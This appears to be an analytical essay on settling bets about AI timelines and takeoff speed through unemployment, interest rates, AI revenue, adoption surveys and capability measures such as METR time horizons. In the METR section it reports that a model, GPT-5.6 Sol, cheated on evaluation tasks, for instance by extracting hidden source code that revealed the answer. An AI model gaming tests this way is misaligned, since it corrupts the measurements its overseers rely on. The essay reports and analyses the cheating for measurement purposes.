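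At one in three, Grilo could stake $2 to win $1, and the other side would need a probability above a third to accept. That is a high probability for someone whose forecast is about software engineers in 2031. The US labour force is about 167 million people, so a rise in unemployment from 4% to 8% would put almost seven million more people out of work within three years. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Someone who agreed with him could accept a threshold of 8%, but might want a deadline of 2030.

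Statistical offices publish unemployment figures monthly, so bets on unemployment can be settled sooner than bets on output. But unemployment depends heavily on the business cycle. The US rate exceeded 8% after the 2008 financial crisis and again in 2020, and AI caused neither rise. Someone betting that AI will raise unemployment would therefore also win in a deep enough recession.

The unemployment rate can also miss job losses caused by AI, because it counts only people who are looking for work. Suppose 62 out of 100 adults are in the labour force and 4% of those 62 are unemployed. If AI then takes five people's jobs, the rate rises to about 12% if all five look for new ones, but only to 4.4% if none of them do.

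The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It would fall from 62% to 57% in the second case but not change in the first. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), uses it as the main measure of AI's effect on work. The rate varies much less over the business cycle than unemployment does, and it captures people who leave the labour force for good.

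Ageing also lowers labour force participation, and forecasters disagree about how much. The economists surveyed for the paper expect a rate of 59.2% in 2050 even if AI progresses slowly, while the Congressional Budget Office forecasts an average of 62.1% for 2046 to 2050. The result of a bet on participation in 2050 might therefore depend mostly on demography.

A narrower measure would show an effect sooner. According to research that Karger and colleagues review, after generative AI came into wide use, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. But a Danish study found a similar decline that was unrelated to whether firms had adopted AI, so bettors who agree on the figure could still disagree about what caused it.

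### Why expected AI should raise interest rates

Output and employment change only after AI has had an effect. Interest rates should move as soon as investors expect one. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in an essay on transformative AI, existential risk and real interest rates, meaning rates after subtracting inflation. It runs as follows:

1. People save in order to have more money later, at the cost of spending less now.
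2. If they expect AI to make them much richer, an extra dollar later will be worth less to them than a dollar today. They will want to save less, or to borrow.
3. If they expect AI to kill them, they also have less reason to save.
4. When many people want to save less and borrow more, lenders can charge higher rates.
5. Investors who see this coming will sell long-term bonds now, before rates rise, which lowers bond prices and so raises long-term rates straight away.

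Economists often write the real interest rate as

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *δ* + *θg*,

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly risk of death from AI, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they become richer. Suppose that *ρ* is 1% and *θ* is 1. With growth of 2% and no risk, the rate is 3%. If growth rises to 10%, the rate rises to 11%. If growth stays at 2% but there is a 5% risk of extinction each year, the rate is 8%. Good and bad outcomes both push rates up, so someone who expects a catastrophe could win a bet on interest rates years before it happened.

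Long-term bond rates are the most useful interest rates to track. If investors were certain that growth would jump to 10% in ten years and stay there, the rate on a 30-year bond today would be the average of ten years at 3% and twenty at 11%, or about 8.3%. Governments sell inflation-protected bonds, so anyone can look up a long-term real rate on any working day, and nobody revises it later.

The rate reacts much less if investors are unsure. With the same assumptions, a 10% chance of the boom raises the 30-year rate from 3% to only about 3.3%. A 50% chance raises it to 4.7%, well below the midpoint between 3% and the rate if the boom were certain. This is because people value the bond mainly for the futures in which they will still need the money. A low rate is therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of a boom, but they might still give it a 10% chance, since government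 borrowing or a change in monetary policy could easily move the rate by 0.3 percentage points.

Expected AI progress could raise or lower share prices. AI should raise future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today. If *θ* is 1, the two effects cancel out for the stock market as a whole. Shares in AI companies could still rise, because those companies would earn a larger part of total profits.

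Halperin discussed a number of difficulties with the argument on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* (2025), including secrecy, concentrated wealth and new goods. Each affects a different step:

- **Knowledge.** Investors can't react to what they don't know. The most important evidence may be secret, and the few people who have it may not have enough money to move the bond market.
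- **Who gains.** Step 2 assumes that savers expect to become richer themselves. If they think that AI will take their jobs and enrich a small group of owners, they have a reason to save more, which would lower rates.
- **New goods.** If AI leads to things that no money can buy today, such as much longer lives, an extra dollar might be worth more later than it is now, even to someone who has become rich.

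All three make low interest rates weaker evidence against short timelines. The argument still has some force, because anyone who is sure that investors are wrong can try to profit from the mistake. They will profit only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the money.

Interest rates reflect what investors believe about AI, and investors may be wrong. A bet on interest rates would also probably favor people who expect a slow takeoff over those who expect a fast one. In a slow takeoff, investors would see the economic effects grow for years and have time to react. In a fast takeoff, rates might stay low almost until the end, unless investors had foreseen it.

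### The Chicago Fed's survey

Karger, Halperin, Trammell and colleagues asked people directly how they expected AI to affect the US economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour and could also win prizes for good explanations.

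Respondents first gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and self-driving taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and shortens years of research to months or days.

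An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do now. On average, economists gave the three scenarios 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. Respondents then made one overall forecast of the economy and one for each of the three scenarios. The table gives the median forecasts for yearly growth over five-year periods and for labour force participation:

| | Growth 2025–29, overall | Growth 2025–29, rapid AI | Growth 2045–49, overall | Growth 2045–49, rapid AI | Participation 2050, overall | Participation 2050, rapid AI |
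|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress but expected growth of 2.5%, barely above the recent average of 2.4%. They most often explained this by the decades it took for electricity, cars and personal computers to raise productivity. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Their growth forecast is still higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that the paper compares it with.

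Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expects growth in the late 2040s to be no faster than in the decades after the Second World War. The typical economist's 90th percentile for growth in the late 2040s is 7.0%, and the typical AI expert's is 9.3%. Most respondents would therefore consider the growth in Christiano's offer unlikely even if they knew that AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2030.

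Karger and colleagues compared two scenarios to estimate that AI would eliminate about ten million jobs by 2050. Economists expect labor force participation to fall from 62% to 55.0% if AI progress is rapid and to 59.2% if it is slow. The difference of 4.2 percentage points, multiplied by about 270 million adults, is about 11 million people, which they round down. They caution that the two scenarios would probably differ in other ways too.

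The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 completed the survey, including just two of the famous economists the researchers had hoped to include. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers adjusted the weights for experience and region. This made little difference to the main results.

Karger and colleagues also used the survey to test why people disagree about AI's economic effects. For the long run, they found that experts differed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it would arrive, and differed more within each group than between groups. Cunningham had argued that the disagreement came mainly from different views about how fast AI will improve. A benchmark can't settle a disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy, because two people could both expect AI to pass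 every test and still expect very different growth.

Growth before 2030 would not settle the disagreement either, at least between the typical economist and the typical AI expert, since both expect 2.5%. Their forecasts for the late 2040s differ by 1.8 percentage points if AI progresses rapidly. To bet on that difference, they would have to agree to cancel the bet if progress was slower, find someone to judge which scenario had come true, and wait about twenty years.

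## Using AI revenue and adoption

Bettors who want an indicator between test scores and economic growth can use AI revenue, which can grow for years before it visibly affects national output. OpenAI's run rate (revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a run rate of $81 billion at the end of October. The two total $131 billion, or about 0.1% of world output in 2025, which was $118 trillion according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Even if the two companies' sales doubled every year, they would take more than three years to reach 1% of that output.

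Revenue also shows what buyers think AI is worth, because customers who get nothing useful from a model will usually stop paying. This evidence is weaker when a company sells at a loss. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Some of that loss comes from developing future models, but nobody knows how much customers would buy if OpenAI raised its prices to cover all its costs. Anthropic's operating loss in the same quarter was about 3% of its revenue.

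### Christiano's argument from revenue

In 2023 Paul Christiano proposed revenue as a test of takeoff speed. He thought most people in the debate expected explosive growth eventually but disagreed about how large AI's economic impact would become before then. On the slow-takeoff view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before explosive growth begins. Christiano guessed that the fast-takeoff view allowed for anything from $10 million, about what ten people in a basement might produce, to $10 trillion.

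He spread the fast view's probability evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale. The range covers six tenfold steps, and takeoff is equally likely to begin during each of them. If revenue reaches *R* and takeoff has not begun, the share of the range used up is

*u* = log₁₀(*R* / $10 million) / 6.

Revenue had a probability of only 1 − *u* of getting that far under the fast view, but was practically certain to under the slow view. The likelihood ratio in favour of slow takeoff is therefore 1 / (1 − *u*).

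Christiano estimated that large, general AI systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023. That is two of the six steps, or a third of the range, and favours slow takeoff by a ratio of 3/2. At $100 billion, revenue has covered two thirds of the range and the ratio is 3. The latest revenue run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic add up to $131 billion, which gives a ratio of about 3.2, or 1.7 bits of evidence. Someone who had already taken the first $1 billion into account should multiply their odds of slow takeoff only by a further 3.2/1.5, or about 2.1.

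Under this method, revenue cannot count as evidence for fast takeoff until takeoff begins, which Christiano accepted. Similarly, if one person thinks the world will end on a particular day and another thinks it could end at any time before then, each day that passes without the world ending is evidence against the second person's view.

### Whether fast takeoff predicts anything about revenue

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who leans towards fast takeoff, objected that Christiano had invented a forecast for the other side. Byrnes did not think that language models were an early form of AGI, so he couldn't use his belief in a fast takeoff to predict how much they would earn. He compared it to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium. A physicist would use other knowledge to estimate the half-life, and nobody would say that the law implies every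 half-life is equally likely.

Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed has to include a claim about the years before AGI. If weaker systems transform the world first, takeoff is slow, whatever AGI does later. So someone who expects a fast takeoff must consider some level of earlier impact unlikely, and has to say what that level is. Byrnes could call $1 trillion plausible and $10 trillion unlikely, but Christiano wanted to know what principle would justify the distinction. He saw one consistent way to avoid making a prediction about existing systems, which was to expect AGI so soon that revenue had no time to grow.

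Byrnes suggested that AI short of AGI might become about as important as cars or the internet and then level off. He also thought the first $1 billion of AI revenue had always been obvious, since the translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year and machines had been doing some of its low-quality work since the 1990s. Christiano did not think it had been obvious that a system trained to imitate human text could handle customer support or write useful code.

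Both objections are really about the range. The table gives the likelihood ratio in favour of slow takeoff for four ranges that a believer in fast takeoff might choose, again with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale:

| Range for AI revenue before a fast takeoff | At $1 billion | At $100 billion | At $131 billion | At $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 1.5 | 3 | 3.2 | 6 |
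| $10 million to $100 trillion | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 4 |
| $100 billion to $10 trillion | 1 | 1 | 1.06 | 2 |

Christiano used the first range and was willing to raise its upper end to $100 trillion, which gives the second range. Someone who found the first $1 billion obvious should use the third. The fourth would suit someone who had always expected AI to become a large industry. For that person, almost nothing that has happened so far counts against fast takeoff.

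Byrnes was right that Christiano could not choose the range for him. But a believer in fast takeoff can rely on this objection only if they write down their own range before the revenue arrives. Anyone who raises the lower end each time revenue passes it will never have to update. Under all four ranges, revenue growth from today's level to $1 trillion would shift the odds towards slow takeoff by a further factor of 1.4 to 1.9, so the two sides still have something to bet on.

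### Revenue as evidence about dates

Some people also use revenue to argue about when AGI will arrive. By the time of his exchange with Byrnes, Christiano had raised his probability that scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world from 25% to 50%. He thought the rapid growth in revenue and investment was almost certain if scaling would do this, and about 25% likely if it would not. That likelihood ratio of about 4 would raise 25% to about 57%, slightly above his 50%.

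*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert, 2026) makes a similar argument without a theory of takeoff. Schubert thinks plausible extrapolations of revenue are probably the most direct empirical case that AI will become a large part of the economy within ten years. He thinks hype, which sceptics often blame for the growth, is a better criticism of share prices than of spending by people who use AI every day. In his view, very long timelines require revenue growth to slow dramatically, and those who expect this have to explain why.

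Yarrow Bouchard replied in the comments that the growth was equally compatible with an investment bubble, or with narrow applications that are useful but don't lead to AGI. A revenue chart doesn't show what is causing the growth, so it can't show whether the growth will continue. Another commenter thought that today's systems could drive significant economic growth even if technical problems delayed AGI. A third pointed out that Anthropic had tripled its revenue in one quarter, but warned that the same pace would bring it to about $800 billion a year by the end of 2026.

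Growth has slowed since then. Anthropic's revenue rose by more than 140% in the second quarter of 2026 and by about 47% in the third, and OpenAI's run rate was flat from the end of September to the end of November. At 47% a quarter, Anthropic's revenue would still grow almost fivefold in a year, so this is not yet the dramatic slowdown that Schubert says long timelines require. His argument is convincing about the size of the AI industry, but it supports an early AGI only for people who link the industry's size to the arrival of AGI, as believers in slow takeoff generally do.

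### How OpenAI lost $20 billion without losing a customer

In his exchange with Byrnes, Christiano warned that revenue depends heavily on unimportant accounting questions, such as whether a transaction takes place inside one firm or between two. Three years later, a question of this kind changed OpenAI's reported run rate by $20 billion.

On 29 September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) put the figure at $50 billion. The higher number came from an attempt to make OpenAI comparable with Anthropic, which records sales through partners differently. OpenAI's sales had not fallen. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Claude, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut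 as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI's reported run rate of $40 billion in August had also been adjusted to match Anthropic's method. Comparing that figure with $50 billion in September therefore mixes two methods and understates the growth.

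Suppose two people had bet on whether OpenAI's run rate would pass $60 billion by the end of September, with any major news report to decide it. The bettor who said yes could have collected on 29 September, and the other could have demanded the money back on 8 October. A later bet on OpenAI's year-end run rate could have gone wrong in the same way. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'*, noted a Bloomberg report that OpenAI expected a run rate of $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI was almost there already by Anthropic's method, but still about $20 billion short at the end of November by its own.

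Bettors can't solve this with a single conversion factor. Using Anthropic's method raised OpenAI's figure by about 40%. Using OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's figure by much less, though estimates of the reduction differ. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's cloud partners keep about 16% of what they sell. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that these partners account for 48% of Anthropic's revenue, so subtracting their cut would lower the total by about 8%. But the same Hindustan Times article reports that fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, about 17% of Anthropic's revenue in that period. The $81 billion would fall to about $75 billion under the first estimate and about $67 billion under the second.

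None of this matters much for Christiano's argument, because $20 billion is very little on a scale that runs from $10 million to $10 trillion. Adding it to the combined $131 billion would raise his ratio only from 3.2 to 3.3. But a $20 billion difference could decide a bet with a single threshold.

### What a contract on revenue has to fix

The largest gap is usually between the run rate and booked revenue, the amount a company records in its accounts for a period. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the usage fees of the last 28 days by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). One strong month can therefore raise the run rate sharply.

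For a company that grows steadily, the relation is easy to calculate. If sales grow by a factor of *G* over a year, then

revenue booked in the year = run rate at the end × (1 − 1/*G*) / ln *G*.

If a company's sales grow at a constant percentage rate and double over a year, it books about 72% of its year-end run rate as revenue that year; if they grow tenfold, it books only 39%. Someone who bets that a company's "revenue" will reach $100 billion could therefore be right by run rate when the company has booked less than $40 billion over the year.

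A bet on whether Anthropic's revenue will reach $75 billion in 2026 could resolve differently depending on whether it uses run rate or booked revenue. Anthropic's run rate passed $75 billion in October, but it booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months. To book $75 billion for the year, it would need another $41.8 billion in the fourth quarter, about two and a half times what it booked in the third.

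A contract also has to name its source. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) replaced leaks with official accounts. Such filings must include audited annual accounts, but quarterly figures are often unaudited, and Anthropic's filing states that nobody has independently verified the run rate. OpenAI is still private, and most of its public figures come from anonymous sources, as in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. The annual figure for Anthropic below comes from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

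| Company and date | Revenue | Type | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, start of 2026 | $20 billion | Run rate | Reuters |
| OpenAI, April to June 2026 | $6.7 billion | Booked | OpenAI, according to Reuters |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | Booked | Unnamed person, to Bloomberg |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Almost $50 billion | Run rate | Unnamed person, to Reuters |
| OpenAI, end of November 2026 | About $50 billion | Run rate | Press report by EconoTimes |
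| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Booked | Company filing |
| Anthropic, April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | Booked | Company filing |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Over $65 billion | Run rate | Unnamed sources, to Reuters |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Booked | Company filing |
| Anthropic, 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | Run rate | Company filing, not independently verified |

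Bettors have to agree on which companies' revenue counts. A bet on one company can be decided by a rival's success, since customers who switch from ChatGPT to Claude lower OpenAI's revenue without using less AI. A bet on the whole industry avoids this problem, but large companies rarely publish their AI revenue separately. Amazon, for instance, does not disclose how much of its cloud revenue comes from Anthropic.

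Adding up revenue across the whole industry can also count the same money several times. Suppose a customer outside the industry pays Anthropic $100, Anthropic spends $50 of it on computing from a cloud provider, and the provider spends $30 of that on chips. The three companies together report $180 in revenue, although the customer spent only $100. Counting only sales to customers outside the industry is safest.

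This is difficult because the same company often plays several roles. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, sells Claude to its own customers, and will receive at least $110 billion from Anthropic for computing by 2036. Money that moves from Amazon to Anthropic and back raises Amazon's revenue more directly than Anthropic's. But Anthropic's filing also describes the cloud providers as customers, and five customers that the filing doesn't name provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). Outsiders can't tell whether any of the five are also investors.

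Some revenue may also come from customers the company does not want. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including other AI developers that trained models on Claude's answers. If the company blocks these customers or refunds their money, revenue could fall without a drop in demand.

Inflation matters only for long bets. At 3% annual inflation, $1 trillion in 2035 would be worth about $770 billion in 2026 dollars. A contract can allow for this by stating the threshold in 2026 dollars and naming a price index. Adjusting for the falling price of AI would be much harder, and would make the bet about how much people use AI.

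### Betting on a crash

Sceptics can also bet that the AI market will crash, but they have to decide whether they mean a fall in AI companies' revenue or in their valuations, because the two can move in opposite directions. In October 2026, OpenAI was negotiating to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. By November the valuation was $1.25 trillion, about a tenth lower, although OpenAI had just reported almost 50% more revenue than in the previous quarter.

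By contrast, investors paid $83 a share in Anthropic's IPO, above the original range of $70 to $78, even though its growth had slowed. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* reports that this happened while investors were worried about the cost of AI infrastructure and the high prices of AI companies.

A crash in share prices would mainly show that investors had expected too much, or expected it too soon. Investors could also be wrong to sell, and a recession or a rise in interest rates could bring prices down even if AI kept improving. A long fall in revenue would be much stronger evidence against Schubert's argument, because it would mean that people who had tried AI were choosing to spend less on it. Either could also delay AGI by leaving developers with less money for training.

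### Counting the firms that use AI

Most people who use AI don't pay for it, so revenue leaves them out. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users. That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, more than a billion of whom pay nothing. Adoption surveys count users whether or not they pay.

The best-known series on AI use by American businesses comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which firms report whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The question was once only about using AI to produce goods or services. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened it to cover any business function, so a bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could now answer yes. The reported share of firms using AI rose from about 10% to about 18%.

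The new wording would have decided a bet on whether the share would reach 15% by the end of 2025. The person who expected slow adoption would have lost even if no firm had changed how it used AI. The broader question is probably a better measure of how many firms use AI, because much office work is not directly part of producing anything. But its results aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

Bettors can avoid the problem by quoting the question in the contract and cancelling the bet if the Bureau changes it. They could also agree to convert the threshold. The new wording multiplied the share by about 1.8, so 15% under the old question corresponds to roughly 27% under the new one. The conversion works only for low shares, since the same factor would turn 60% into 108%.

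Even when a survey's wording is fixed, the share of firms using AI is a poor measure of how much they use it. A firm where one employee occasionally asks a chatbot for help counts the same as one that has reorganised all its work around AI. Anthropic's five largest customers paid it about $8.3 billion in nine months, but they would count as only five firms in the survey.

High adoption is a poor test of takeoff views. Someone who expects a fast takeoff can also believe that most firms will use AI for minor tasks before AGI arrives, since such use would hardly affect the economy. Low adoption would be more informative. If AI could do most office work and only a fifth of firms used it for anything, believers in slow takeoff would have to explain how AI would have very large economic effects before AGI.

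## Using measures between test scores and economic output

Benchmarks and adoption surveys don't measure how much useful work AI does, but researchers have built several measures that fall between the two. They time how long people need for tasks that AI can finish, ask experts or clients to judge AI's work, and count what programmers produce with its help. AI companies also estimate how much of their own research AI does.

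### How METR calculates a time horizon

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) publishes what Cunningham considers probably the best concrete measure of AI capability. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has five steps:

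1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can grade. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. If nobody has finished it, a researcher estimates the length.
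3. The AI attempts each task about six to eight times, and each attempt passes or fails.
4. METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the length of a task, the chance of success is *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), and METR chooses the *h* and *β* that best match what the AI did.
5. The 50% horizon is *h*, because *p* is one half when *t* = *h*. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

If *h* is two hours and *β* is 0.86, the AI has an 80% chance of success on a 24-minute task and a 23% chance on an eight-hour task. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

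A horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, and AI usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would. The AI's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

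METR measures a task's length by timing people who are new to the project, so its tasks look longer than they would if insiders were timed. When Kwa and colleagues tested real repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI's results were in line with what the contractors' times would predict. A task that METR counts as eight hours might therefore take an experienced employee between half an hour and an hour and a half.

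In the 2025 paper, 50% horizons ranged from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks about a work week long and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

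### How a better model can get a shorter horizon

Because the 50% horizon is read off a fitted curve, it can fall when a model does better on easy tasks. In March, METR (2026) took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. Occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope gently, so it crossed 50% later. Without them, the curve was steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubled. Somebody who had bet that a model's 50% horizon would reach ten hours could have lost because the model had stopped failing easy tasks.

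METR also has few long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and people had been timed on only five of those. METR's later analysis suggests that 80% of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the truth. With so few long tasks, a handful can change the measured horizon. If METR leaves out the tasks it has made public, Opus 4.6's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a few public tasks in AI research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

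*How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

The January enlargement also changed the scores of old models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. This would have reversed the outcome of a bet on whether GPT-5 could handle three-hour tasks. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

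The largest disagreement came in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with such attempts:

| Treatment of attempts that cheated | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
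|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It had warned in May that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The November update added much longer tasks, so bettors have to check whether their threshold refers to the old task set or the new one. They also can't assume METR will test a particular model. By September it had published no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

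These errors matter less in a bet on when AI will pass a high threshold than in a bet on one model's score. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a measurement that is too high by a factor of two makes the crossing date only 3.6 months earlier. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the trend than in any single value, because a set of tasks that is too easy tends to inflate every model's horizon. But the highest value for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than 16 months of progress at that rate. Bettors can use time horizons for bets lasting several years if they agree on the set of tasks, the success rate and the treatment of cheating. A horizon is not much better than an ordinary benchmark as a test of takeoff, because people on both sides can expect AI to finish very long tasks before AGI.

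A long time horizon on tasks that a computer can grade also does not imply good judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble the part of research that involves deciding what is worth doing.

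### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI takes a different approach to the problem that individual benchmarks saturate. Its Epoch Capabilities Index gives every model an ability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty. Epoch then finds the values that best fit all the published scores at once. It can compare an old model that took only easy tests with a new one that took only hard ones, as long as enough models took both kinds. Since *C* has no maximum, the index keeps rising as long as developers have harder tests to add.

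Epoch sets GPT-5 at 150 on its scale and gave GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. Points have no meaning outside the scale, so bettors have to choose a threshold by comparing it with the scores of models whose abilities they know.

Epoch estimates all the scores together, so adding a model or a benchmark can change the scores of models that nobody has retested. For example, the score of OpenAI's o1 is 142.3 in one of Epoch's tables and 142.7 in a later one. Scores rose about 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra, and at that pace 0.4 points is around nine days of progress. A change that small matters only if a model scores very close to the threshold on the last day of a bet. Bettors can avoid this risk by saving a copy of Epoch's table on the deadline.

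A bet on whether progress is speeding up depends much more on the choice of models. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and examined Anthropic's own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and the estimate rose because it now included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) grants that with public models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump with no other change of pace.

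According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Two people who bet on a speed-up of 1.8 times would have to agree on which models count, and which earlier years to compare them with, before they could tell who won.

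### Judging paid work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both test AI on the kind of work people are paid to do, but their results differ greatly. OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing, and supplied the files needed to do them. Other professionals then compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model matched or beat the expert in about 48% of the comparisons.

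The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index a month later. They bought 240 finished projects from freelancers, including video animations, architectural plans and computer games, and gave AI agents the same instructions and files. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version in place of the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Because the two scores were published only a month apart, the gap between them shows how much results depend on a benchmark's design, though neither score is a guide to the models of late 2026.

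The projects are much bigger. A typical one took the freelancer more than 11 hours, and some took over a hundred. If a project had five stages, and the AI had an independent 48% chance of doing each one well enough, it would complete the whole project with a probability of

0.48⁵ ≈ 2.5%.

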